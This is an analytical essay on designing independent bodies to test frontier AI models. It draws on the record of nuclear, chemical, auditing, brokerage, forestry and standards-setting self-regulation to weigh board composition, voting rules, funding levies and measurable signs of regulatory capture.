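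Hausman's explanation is that an outage costs a company selling at market prices its profits, while a regulated utility could often recover its costs from customers. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai corrected what they considered problems in the data and method, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The safest reading of the exchange is that safety did not get worse, which is still surprising if one expected the new owners to cut corners.

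Both groups of reactors belonged to INPO, so the comparison can't measure INPO's effect. The comparison does show that a profit motive can support safety when an unsafe plant stops earning. In a summary of her study, Hausman (2014) warns that this depends on a regulator that can shut unsafe plants, and that owners may skip repairs on a plant they are about to close for good. She adds that nobody can directly measure the most important risk, that of a catastrophe. A lab would face the same pressure as a reactor owner only if somebody could take an unsafe model off the market.

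### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

The chemical industry also acted after a disaster, the December 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1985, and the American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. For more than a decade they mostly judged their own compliance.

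The association could expel members, but *Changing Business as Usual* cites an analysis that credited the programme's success more to peer pressure, with executives from leading firms pressing laggards at industry meetings. That analysis assumed the programme had succeeded, an assumption Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could compare members' plants with other plants of similar size in the same line of business from 1987 to 1996. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly.

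In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, using a statistical method that tries to correct for firms choosing whether to join. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the plants they studied was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing between three and four years of progress.

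In a companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, the same two economists looked at accidents at 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2010. Here Responsible Care seemed to cut accidents by about 3 a year for every 100 plants, or 69 percent.

Both results depend on the same kind of correction for self-selection, so both could be wrong if its assumptions are. The accident study also covers years after 2001, when the association began to require outside certification, so certification may explain part of the gain. Still, the two results are plausible together. An explosion destroys the owner's plant, makes the news and embarrasses every chemical company. Few people can trace routine emissions to one factory, and those emissions don't harm its competitors. Executives at an industry meeting will therefore press a colleague about explosions well before emissions. Peer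 pressure among AI labs would probably also do little to prevent slow or untraceable harms.

### Auditors who reviewed one another

From the late 1970s until 2002, the large American audit firms, which check that companies' accounts are honest, also checked one another. Each firm chose and paid another accounting firm to review its work. The Public Oversight Board, a panel of respected outsiders, oversaw the system, but the profession funded the board. In 2000, when the board planned special reviews of whether firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients, the accountants' own organisation told it that it would not pay for the reviews.

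Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts for years. About a month later, Deloitte published a clean review of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. The Public Oversight Board then voted to dissolve itself in protest because the SEC's chairman had discussed a replacement for it with the accounting firms without consulting the board.

In *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox (2005) found that audit firms gained clients after a clean review and lost them after a critical one, which suggests that clients found the old system's reviews informative. A system can therefore give buyers some information about the ordinary firms in an industry and still fail to discipline the largest ones.

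Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. More than 600 small auditors left the market after the law passed, and DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that the departing firms had tended to do lower-quality work.

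Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies that list their shares in the United States. These auditors must register with the PCAOB, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors whom the inspectors could visit were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients' profits showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups did not differ in these ways before inspections began. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that investors in the United States also reacted more strongly to companies' reported profits once the companies' auditors came under inspection, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

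These studies are good evidence that outside inspection improved audits, although they measure signs of quality rather than frauds prevented. They also don't show whether tougher peer review would have done as well. The old peer reviews may have been more useful to clients. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found that clients did not respond to PCAOB inspection reports as they had to peer reviews. One likely reason is that the PCAOB's reports give no overall verdict, and the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

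Outside control made the PCAOB dependent on the government. In 2010 the Supreme Court gave the SEC the power to dismiss the board's members at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and hand its work to the SEC, but the Senate's rules on budget bills kept the measure out of the final law. The SEC's new chairman pushed out the board's chair that summer. In January 2026 the SEC named a former Ernst & Young partner as chairman, along with three other new members, leaving only one member of the old board. The board's 2026 budget is about 9 percent smaller than the one before. None of this required the audit firms' votes, so an industry that cannot control a board's members can still hope for a government that will replace them.

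### FINRA under the SEC

FINRA dates from 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public has to join. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove a governor for serious misconduct.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) collects several complaints from critics who think FINRA is too gentle with the firms that pay for it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting brokerage firms ahead of small investors, and whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at the biggest companies. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted",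 but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities lawyers, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label.

FINRA has answers to some of this. Its rule gives a firm that meets the criteria one chance to cut its staff before the label applies, so an empty list could mean that risky firms shrank. In 2022 it removed the upper limit on fines for many serious offences by mid-size and large firms. The year before, it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, FINRA's largest fine ever and about 6 percent of the company's 2020 revenue. In 2016 alone, it expelled 24 firms and barred 517 individuals. It can bar somebody only after proving a violation, and the SEC can overturn the penalty.

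Those counts don't settle the argument, because Bennett's complaint is about large firms, and FINRA could expel dozens of tiny firms without acting against a large one. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) has the best data on brokers' conduct. It uses FINRA's public records on every American financial adviser from 2005 to 2015 and finds that 7 percent had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found another in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. These figures suggest that FINRA doesn't remove enough bad brokers. But there is no similar market with a different regulator for comparison, and the public can see the problem only because FINRA, unlike INPO, publishes such records.

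#### The limits on a private enforcer

A court has recently limited how quickly FINRA can punish. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a small Utah brokerage, for misusing customers' money. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of defying the panel's order to stop and began a second, faster proceeding to expel it at once. Alpine sued, arguing that the Constitution bars a private organisation from using government power without government control.

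In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington partly agreed. It held that FINRA could not expel Alpine through the fast proceeding before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the firm would be out of business by then. The court did not stop FINRA from hearing the case or find its whole system unlawful, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling.

Having to wait for agency review would be awkward for a safety body modelled on FINRA. Action against a broker who cheats customers can usually wait a few weeks, but a model that is breaking into hospital computer systems has to be stopped sooner. If a private tester has the power to halt a model, the agency overseeing the tester needs staff on call who can confirm or lift the order within hours. Otherwise the agency should give the order itself, on the tester's advice.

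### When member-run enforcement improves safety

Firms press one another on safety when they expect to suffer for one another's mistakes. Nuclear utilities expected this, and chemical companies seem to have expected it for accidents. Auditors were in nearly the opposite position. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, the other large firms took over most of its clients, so a firm that reviewed a rival too leniently could profit if the rival failed. AI labs may share a reputation as the utilities did, or they may be closer to the auditors. If one lab's model caused a disaster, customers might abandon AI, or they might switch to another lab. The labs would have more reason to police one another if governments responded by restricting all of them, as they did with nuclear power.

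The members also need a severe penalty. A firm expelled from a chemical trade association loses a logo and some lobbying, whereas a utility that left INPO would have risked its insurance. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, thinks in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance could discipline AI developers too. He favours a specialised insurer, preferably owned jointly by the developers, which would cover a few major labs against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He doubts that one would form unless the government required labs to buy such cover. The nuclear case suggests that an insurer cares only about the losses it has to pay, so the policy would have to cover harm to outsiders, with a high limit, before its premiums reflected much of the risk to the public.

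Finally, the members must believe that a regulator will step in if they fail. *Changing Business as Usual* gives two examples of what happens without that threat. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended it four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged a fall in house prices. Electric utilities persuaded the government to leave toxic coal ash to a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

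A member-run body should also stay out of politics. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling, many of which the government adopted as law, and it also lobbied against regulation. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards had become a "lowest common denominator" that almost any operator could meet. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, partly because lobbying would damage its credibility.

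Where these conditions hold, member-run inspection has an advantage in recruiting experts. INPO pays industry salaries, which government agencies rarely can, and borrows people who recently ran similar plants. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw on nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary bodies can put labs' expertise to similar use. That is a good argument for letting labs' engineers inspect one another's testing, but a weaker one for letting labs decide what happens to a lab that fails. The records of these four bodies suggest that a body judging frontier models should use peers as inspectors and have outsiders appoint its board and impose penalties.

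Secrecy may make peer inspection harder for AI labs than for nuclear utilities. Reactors come in a few well-known designs, so a visiting engineer learns little that his own company could use against its host. The head of the offshore drilling regulator worried that oil companies would not open their rigs to rivals, who could learn more from a visit. An engineer from a competing lab who spent two weeks studying an unreleased model could also learn a great deal. Permanent inspectors, with limits on where they may work afterwards, would be safer than engineers borrowed from other labs.

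### Signs of capture that an observer can measure

Capture is hard to prove, but some of its symptoms can be counted, in outside-run bodies as well as member-run ones.

One is whether breaking the rules pays. A fine deters a firm only if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of being fined, F is the fine and G is what the firm gains by breaking the rule. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, did most of the counting for the PCAOB in 2019. Over the board's first 16 years, its inspectors had found 808 seriously defective audits by the four largest firms. Its enforcement cases against those firms and their staff covered 21 audits, so p was about 2.6 percent. If a thin audit saved a firm $200,000, the fine would have to exceed $7.7 million to remove the gain. The four firms' fines came to $6.5 million in total.

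Lawsuits, lost clients and lower pay for the partner responsible may also deter bad audits, and not every defective audit breaks a rule. But the gap is very wide, and the audit firms neither elected nor funded this board. Taking enforcement powers away from an industry does not guarantee that anyone will use them.

Another symptom is lighter treatment of large members. Stavros Gadinis (2012), in *The SEC and the Financial Industry*, found that the SEC more often charged only the company in cases against large brokerages, while at small firms it more often charged individuals, who could then lose their careers. An observer can make the same comparison for any body that publishes its cases, as long as the offences are similar.

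When staff move to the firms they policed, the move alone is weak evidence of capture, though the concern is sometimes justified. In 2015 a PCAOB inspector took a job at KPMG and brought a confidential list of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG used the leaked information to fix its work, and in 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million over this and cheating on training exams. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied 336 SEC lawyers and found that, on the whole, those who later left for private firms had been tougher at the agency, perhaps to show off their skills. There was some evidence of the opposite among lawyers in Washington. About a third of INPO's technical staff are on loan from the industry or otherwise attached to it, so simply counting such moves would make INPO look thoroughly captured.

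| Sign | What to count | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules pays | The average fine times the chance of a fine, against the gain | Lawsuits or lost customers may do the deterring |
| Large members get off lightly | Penalties for similar offences at large and small members, including bans on individuals | Large members may cooperate more or repair the damage |
| Sanctions go unused | How often the body uses each sanction, against how many members meet its published criteria | The threat may be enough |
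| Inspectors go easy on future employers | The grades inspectors gave firms that later hired them, against colleagues' grades for the same firms | Well-run firms may hire more inspectors |
| Outsiders find the failures | The share of serious failures that journalists, courts or victims uncovered first | The failures may be of a new kind |
| Toughness costs the body money | Budget changes after a year of heavy penalties or an unwelcome inquiry | The whole industry may be cutting back |

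None of these alone would satisfy Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires evidence that the industry meant to bend the rules. If several worsened together, a legislature would have enough reason to start asking questions, which requires much less evidence than abolishing the body.

An outsider could fill in most of this table for FINRA and a good part of it for the PCAOB. For INPO almost every cell would be blank, because its grades and reports are secret. Secrecy may well be justified when the aim is to get engineers to admit mistakes, and the NRC sees enough of the industry to notice if INPO became too lenient. A body that vouches for AI models to the public has less reason for secrecy. Its charter could keep the details of each inspection private but require it to publish its penalties, the reasons for them, and how often it found a failure before anyone else did.

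## Allocating board seats, votes and funding

A charter that lets outsiders appoint the board of a safety body must still set how many seats each group gets, how many votes pass a rule, and who funds the body. These details can undermine the rest of the design. If three labs each hold one seat on an 11-member board, together they can block a rule that needs nine votes but not one that needs eight.

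### Equal chambers

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, sets rules for managing forests and allows its label on timber from forests that follow them. Its members, who include timber companies, environmental groups, trade unions and indigenous organisations, sit in three chambers for economic, environmental and social interests. Each chamber has a third of the votes, regardless of its size, and elects four of the 12 directors. Within each chamber, members from richer countries hold half the votes and members from poorer countries hold the other half. A motion at the general assembly needs a majority in every chamber to pass.

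A timber company that persuades 50 suppliers to join gains influence only inside the economic chamber, which still holds a third of the votes. A decision needs a majority in each of the three chambers, so two chambers can't outvote the third. This also lets a small group block almost any decision. The richer countries' half of the economic chamber has a sixth of all the votes, and if it votes together it can deny its chamber a majority.

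The FSC's founders at first gave economic interests only a quarter of the votes, then moved to three chambers with equal votes in 1996. Greenpeace International, a founding supporter, still left in 2018 because it thought the FSC was failing to protect forests in several countries.

### Balance and consensus

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, accredits the organisations that write many American standards. Its *Essential Requirements* sort the people voting on a standard into categories, usually producers, users and people with a general interest. No category should have more than a third of the members on a safety standard, or a majority on other standards. A body can show consensus if most of its members vote and at least two thirds of the votes, excluding abstentions, are in favour. It must also consider every objection and try to resolve it.

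The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives each participating country one vote. A standard passes if two thirds of those countries approve it and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against. Either rule prevents a bare majority from overriding a large minority.

A balanced committee doesn't help if another body makes the final decision. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, which writes the electrical code that most American states adopt, considered allowing plastic conduit for wiring. Its expert panel approved the change, but the final decision belonged to the annual meeting, where any member could vote and almost anyone could become a member. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and attend, and group leaders told them when to vote. The meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had broken none of the association's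 rules, but in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that they could still be liable under antitrust law.

### National delegations and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. In 2021 CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, set up a joint committee called JTC 21 to write those standards. The European Commission explains that if it approves a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, which makes these standards unusually powerful.

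The 34 national members of CEN and CENELEC, such as Germany's DIN, send experts to JTC 21 and vote on its drafts, with larger countries' votes counting for more. Companies don't have votes, but a Google engineer can take part as one of a country's experts. Although the Commission's officials attend only as observers without votes, the Commission keeps control because it requests the standards, can refuse to list them, and can write its own specifications if they are not good enough. The European Parliament and national governments can object to a standard after the Commission has listed it.

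The formula balances countries but not the interests within each country's delegation. A January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found that 55 percent of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted came from companies or consultancies. When the Observatory later complained, the Commission replied with a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be right if the survey classed self-employed consultants as independents and the report classed them as business representatives. Outsiders can't check, because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login, and the platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

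Four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions have a legal right to take part but no votes. The EU gives them a combined average of about €4.2 million a year for their work on standards of all kinds. One of the four, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), told a meeting of committee officers that it can influence votes only through the national bodies and doesn't have 34 experts to send to them. ETUC (2026) described its right to give a formal opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth".

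Chairing a group can matter more than having a vote. The small-firms organisation chairs the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the law. The unions run the inclusiveness group. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Some campaigners, including staff from the non-profit SaferAI, attended as members of national delegations.

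#### The delays

The Commission had asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. That month, CEN and CENELEC expected the work to take much of 2025 and part of 2026 (Euronews, 2025). The Commission blamed the delay more on a shortage of technical experts than on the number of interests represented. Long arguments also caused some of the delay. At the end of 2025, the group writing the risk management standard was still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions.

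In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC assigned a small group of existing experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also dropped the final vote on any draft that did well in its public enquiry, the stage at which anyone in a member country can comment. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then be held for the standard's next version. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

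By early December 2026 the committee had produced one standard with legal effect. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures and records that an AI provider must keep, and took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert. Germany's public enquiry on the risk management standard closed on November 11, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists its publication for the end of March 2027. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, to give standards time to be ready, most of the rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI used as a safety component in regulated products from August 2028.

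So a slow standards committee has, in effect, delayed a law. There is no evidence that the companies on the committee stalled on purpose. But a legislature that makes a rule depend on a standard should decide in advance what applies if the standard is late, because otherwise anyone who can delay the standard can also delay the rule.

#### What outsiders can see

The committee's agendas, minutes and membership are not public. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, which publish their members and require them to have no conflicts of interest. The Commission answered that banning conflicts of interest would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, and with them much of the technical knowledge. This is a good reason not to impose a ban, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know about the conflicts.

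The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of November 25, found no maladministration by the Commission. The Ombudsman was satisfied that the Commission reviews standards properly before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies to open up their procedures. The Commission had already proposed a reform that would require these bodies to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* says the reform would also cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four. The Parliament and the national governments still have to agree to the reform.

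A body that tests frontier models probably can't wait four years either. National delegations suit a standard that many countries will use, and they could help an international tester gain acceptance abroad. But a smaller board with its own staff is likely to be faster for a single country's tester.

### An 11-seat board

Suppose a new testing body has 11 board seats. Six belong to independent members, three to labs, one to the government and one to a developer of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The table shows what each group can do depending on how many votes are needed to pass a rule.

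| Votes needed | Help the six independents need | Who can block them |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | None | Nobody, if they agree |
| 7 | One other member | All five of the others together |
| 8 | Two other members | Any four of the others, such as three labs and one ally |
| 9 | Three other members | Any three of the others, such as the three labs |

An ordinary two-thirds rule requires eight of the 11 votes. If the labs oppose a new test, the independents need both the government and the open-source developer, so each can ask for something in return. The open-source developer might ask for an exemption for downloadable models, which are the hardest to withdraw after a mistake.

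Under a simple majority, six independents can pass a strict rule, but the other five members can also pass a lax one if they win over a single independent. The charter can reduce this risk by requiring six votes to tighten a safety rule and eight to loosen one. People will disagree about whether some changes tighten or loosen a rule, especially when a new test is harder in one respect and easier in another. The charter could leave that decision to the independents, or treat any doubtful change as loosening.

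Attendance also matters. If two independents are absent and everyone else comes, nine members are present and a majority is five. The four remaining independents are one vote short, but the three labs, the government and the open-source developer together have the five votes they need if a lab's member calls a vote that day.

A minimum attendance rule can make this worse. If nine members must be present, the three labs can stop any meeting by staying away. A better rule counts votes against all 11 seats, however many members attend, so that no group gains a majority from another's absence. The appointing authority should also name two substitute independents, so that illness doesn't delay rulemaking.

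How board members are classified also matters. Three labs hold 27 percent of the seats, which is within ANSI's limit of a third for safety standards. But the open-source developer also makes models, and if it counts as a producer, the industry holds four seats, or 36 percent, which is over the limit. A retired lab executive who still owns shares in the lab shouldn't count as independent.

#### When labs choose the independents

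All of these calculations assume that the independents would vote differently from the labs. If the labs nominate them, this may not be true.

If one of the six independent members reliably sides with the labs, the labs have four votes and can block anything under the eight-vote rule without another ally. Under a simple majority, the other five independents can no longer pass a rule alone. If two side with the labs, the labs have five votes and need only the open-source developer to reach a simple majority. If three do, the labs have a majority on their own, even though the charter still classes all six members as independent.

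Labs that nominate board members can skew the board without anyone being corrupt. They only have to prefer candidates who already think current tests are strict enough, and many honest experts do. Letting the government pick from the labs' list changes little, because the labs have already left out the people they fear.

Research on company boards suggests that directors may feel some loyalty to whoever was in charge when they were chosen. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured the share of directors at American companies who had joined after the chief executive took office. Boards with a larger share of these directors were less likely to dismiss the chief executive for poor performance, and they paid the chief executive more. This was true even when the directors who joined later were formally independent. Another possible explanation is that companies doing well kept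 their chief executives longer and so replaced more directors, though the researchers tried to allow for this.

Thomas's proposal for a body modelled on FINRA would require outside members to have the support of most industry members, so industry members could block a candidate. A safer charter would let the labs comment publicly on a candidate but not nominate or veto one.

The government shouldn't be able to replace all the independents at once either, as the recent changes at the PCAOB show. If the six serve single six-year terms and one term ends each year, a president in office for four years fills four of the six seats. If the president and an outside body, such as a national academy of sciences, take turns appointing members, the president fills only two. Members who can't serve a second term also have no reason to please anyone in the hope of being reappointed. They might still hope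 for a job at a lab, so the charter should bar them from taking one for a few years after they leave.

### Dues, levies and the threat to leave

A lab that has lost a vote can still threaten to stop paying. Suppose the body costs $30 million a year, and five labs pay voluntary dues of $10 million, $8 million, $6 million, $4 million and $2 million. Staff contracts and secure computers are fixed costs of $18 million, and the other $12 million pays for testing. If the lab paying $10 million leaves, the body has only $2 million for testing after its fixed costs. A lab that supplies a third of the budget can therefore threaten to cut spending on testing by five sixths.

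The other labs could make up the difference if each paid 50% more. The second-largest would owe $12 million instead of $8 million, while its biggest rival paid nothing and released models without waiting for the tests. If the second-largest lab left too, the remaining three would have to pay two and a half times their original dues. A sensible board would foresee this and might drop the rule that the largest lab dislikes before anyone mentioned leaving, so the minutes would show no threat.

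Now suppose the labs owe a levy for five years under a fixed formula and must give two years' notice before leaving. A lab that gives notice today still owes $20 million, so the board can pass the rule and has two years to find other money or cut its fixed costs. A lab's threat to leave gets stronger as the five years run out, so the labs' commitments should end in different years.

| | Annual voluntary dues | Five-year levy with two years' notice |
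|---|---|---|
| Money lost in the first year if the largest lab leaves | $10 million | None |
| Testing budget in that year | $2 million | $12 million |
| When a threat to leave is strongest | Every year, before renewal | Near the end of the five years |
| Main drawback | The board learns to avoid upsetting large payers | A bad tester keeps its income |

Levies protect incompetent bodies as well as independent ones, so someone other than the labs should review a body's work before each renewal of its levy.

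A notice period protects a body's funding only if someone can collect the money owed. The United States gave the World Health Organization a year's notice in January 2025 and left in January 2026, still owing about $260 million in dues. The organisation cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. It couldn't sue the United States, but a testing body with a proper contract could sue a lab. A law that made payment a condition of selling models would be stronger, because a lab that stopped paying would have to stop selling them.

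Rosenbacke and colleagues want participating labs to pay into a common fund that an independent body manages, so that no lab pays the people who inspect it. They judge independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. But labs can still threaten to leave, as in the example above, where all the money is already in a common fund. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with a contract and passing a law later, as happened in American banking, where the New York clearing house examined its own member banks long before the United States had a central bank. Under this plan, the body would depend on the contract's exit clause for protection until the law passed, and the labs would be negotiating that clause.

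In accounting, a levy replaced voluntary funding for one standards board. In 2001 the trustees of the foundation behind international accounting standards asked Enron for $100,000 a year for five years. Enron's auditor reported that an Enron executive wanted to know whether paying would bring access to the people writing the standards. After Enron collapsed, Congress funded the American accounting standards board through a compulsory fee on listed companies, so it no longer had to ask them for donations.

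Members who pay more shouldn't get more votes. At ETSI, Europe's telecoms standards body, companies join directly, and those with larger turnover pay more and can cast more votes. A 2022 EU law allows only national standards bodies to take the main decisions at ETSI on standards that the European Commission requests. It followed worries about the influence of large companies from outside Europe.

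A standards body may also earn part of its income by selling its documents, which affects how open it can be. DIN charges €173.40 or more for the draft AI risk management standard, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026). The Commission says that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. But in 2024 the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards of this kind, Euronews (2024) reported, and the Commission's reform would make them free. The national bodies would then need another source of income, most obviously governments and the companies on the committees. A safety body should avoid this problem by publishing its standards for free from the start and including the cost in the levy.

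### How mixed boards compare with business-run ones

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western clothing brands responded with two safety schemes. About 200 brands, mainly European, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with global and Bangladeshi trade unions. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, provided a neutral chair. Fewer than 30 North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Its board had company representatives and outside experts, but unions were not parties to the agreement.

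Both schemes inspected factories, published the results and barred members from buying from owners who refused to make repairs. By 2018 the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85 percent of the hazards found in its initial inspections. The Alliance reported 93 percent when it closed at the end of that year. By these figures, the business-run Alliance did at least as well as the Accord.

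The repair figures are not a fair test of the two boards. The Accord covered about 1,600 factories, more than twice as many as the Alliance. Each scheme counted its own repairs, and the Alliance's figure is from several months later. Factories that the Alliance dropped no longer counted against it. Some factories supplied brands in both schemes, so one scheme's inspectors may have prompted repairs that the other reported. The schemes had also agreed on common inspection standards, which makes similar results less surprising.

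The schemes differed more in how they held brands to their promises. The Accord was a binding contract, and unions could take a brand to arbitration for breaking it. They brought two cases, accusing brands of failing to make suppliers repair factories on time and to help pay for the repairs. Both cases were settled, and one brand agreed in 2018 to pay $2.3 million, mostly for factory repairs. Workers had no equivalent power over Alliance companies. *When Industrial Democracy Meets Corporate Social Responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke 2018) treats this as the main contrast between the schemes, since the Accord gave workers' representatives a share of control and the Alliance offered workers protection.

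A business-run scheme can still improve safety. Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) reports an experiment run with the Alliance in 84 factories. About half, chosen at random, entered a programme that made owners run the joint worker and manager safety committees the law already required. These factories complied better with the law and showed small improvements in safety, with no sign of harm to wages or employment. Random selection makes this better evidence than the repair figures, but the experiment tested the programme, not the Alliance's board.

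#### Two forest labels

The American timber industry's trade association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) soon after the FSC appeared. The initiative later separated from the association. Its board, like the FSC's, now has equal numbers of economic, environmental and social members, but the two organizations choose directors differently. FSC members elect their chambers' directors, and any qualifying group can join and vote. SFI has no such membership, and its existing board chooses new members.

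The Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) covers much more forest in North America than the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) does. *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Devin Judge-Lord, Constance McDermott and Benjamin Cashore, 2020) compares the two programmes' American rules over about two decades. Both programmes added requirements, but the FSC's rules remained more prescriptive, with tighter limits on the size of clear-cuts, for example. Competition between the programmes did not make their rules equally strict.

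Stricter rules are not evidence that forests did better. Allen Blackman and two colleagues (2018) compared FSC-certified forests in Mexico with similar uncertified ones and found no significant effect on deforestation. The label may have gone to forests that were already well managed. Robert Heilmayr and Eric Lambin (2016) found better results in Chile, where three private schemes tried to stop landowners from replacing natural forest with plantations. The schemes cut this deforestation by 2 to 23 percent on participating properties. The schemes with more cooperation between environmental groups and timber companies did better than the more confrontational ones. This is some support for mixed control, but three schemes in one country are weak evidence for how to divide the votes.

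#### The case against multi-stakeholder bodies

MSI Integrity, a non-profit, spent about a decade studying bodies in which companies and civil society set standards together. Its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 of them, including the FSC, and concluded that they had failed to protect people from abuse by companies. Few gave board seats to the people they were meant to protect. Campaign groups were formally equal to companies but had far less money and staff, so companies could outlast them in long negotiations. Monitoring was weak, and people who had been harmed seldom received any remedy. The report also argued that membership improved companies' reputations while taking up the energy of groups that might otherwise have campaigned for laws.

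Defenders of such bodies reply that voluntary schemes appear mostly where governments have not acted, so they should be compared with having no scheme. They also object to judging 40 bodies with very different rules as a group. Both replies have some force. MSI Integrity mostly studied how the bodies were designed and run, and had few studies comparing outcomes with and without a scheme. It therefore lacked evidence that the bodies work, which is a weaker finding than evidence that they don't.

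Still, its complaints about unequal resources fit JTC 21 well, where unions can't send an expert to every national body. Under the Accord, by contrast, unions had a contract they could enforce, and MSI Integrity prefers schemes of that kind, which workers help to lead. On the 11-seat board, a consumer group with one seat and no staff would probably achieve little. It would achieve more with a paid technical team, the right to see test results and the right to sue if the body ignored its charter. These would be worth more than a second seat.

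Mixed boards also provoke competition. Timber companies that disliked the FSC could soon join another label, and labs that lose votes on a mixed board could set up their own tester. A government can prevent this by accepting certificates from only one body, or by setting minimum rules that every tester must follow.

### Review and amendment

Tests for frontier models will go out of date within months. ANSI requires its standards bodies to revise, reaffirm or withdraw each standard every five years, which is far too slow for these tests. The testing body should review each test at least once a year, and whenever a model does something that the test should have caught.

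A rule that comes up for review should stay in force until the board replaces it. If a rule instead lapses unless eight members vote to renew it, four members can repeal it by voting no or not attending. Promises to improve a rule later should have a deadline. CEN and CENELEC said that work on the next version of each accelerated standard would begin immediately after publication, but they gave no date for finishing it. A charter can give the board a deadline, such as six months, for answering every comment it has put off.

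Whole agreements can expire too. A fixed end date gives everyone a chance to correct mistakes, but it also lets the governed firms bargain for seats. The Accord ran for five years, and when its term ended in 2018, factory owners and the Bangladeshi government fought in court to push it out of the country. In the settlement that followed, its work inside Bangladesh passed to a new council of factory owners, brands and unions. Owners have a third of the seats on the council, though they had none on the original committee.

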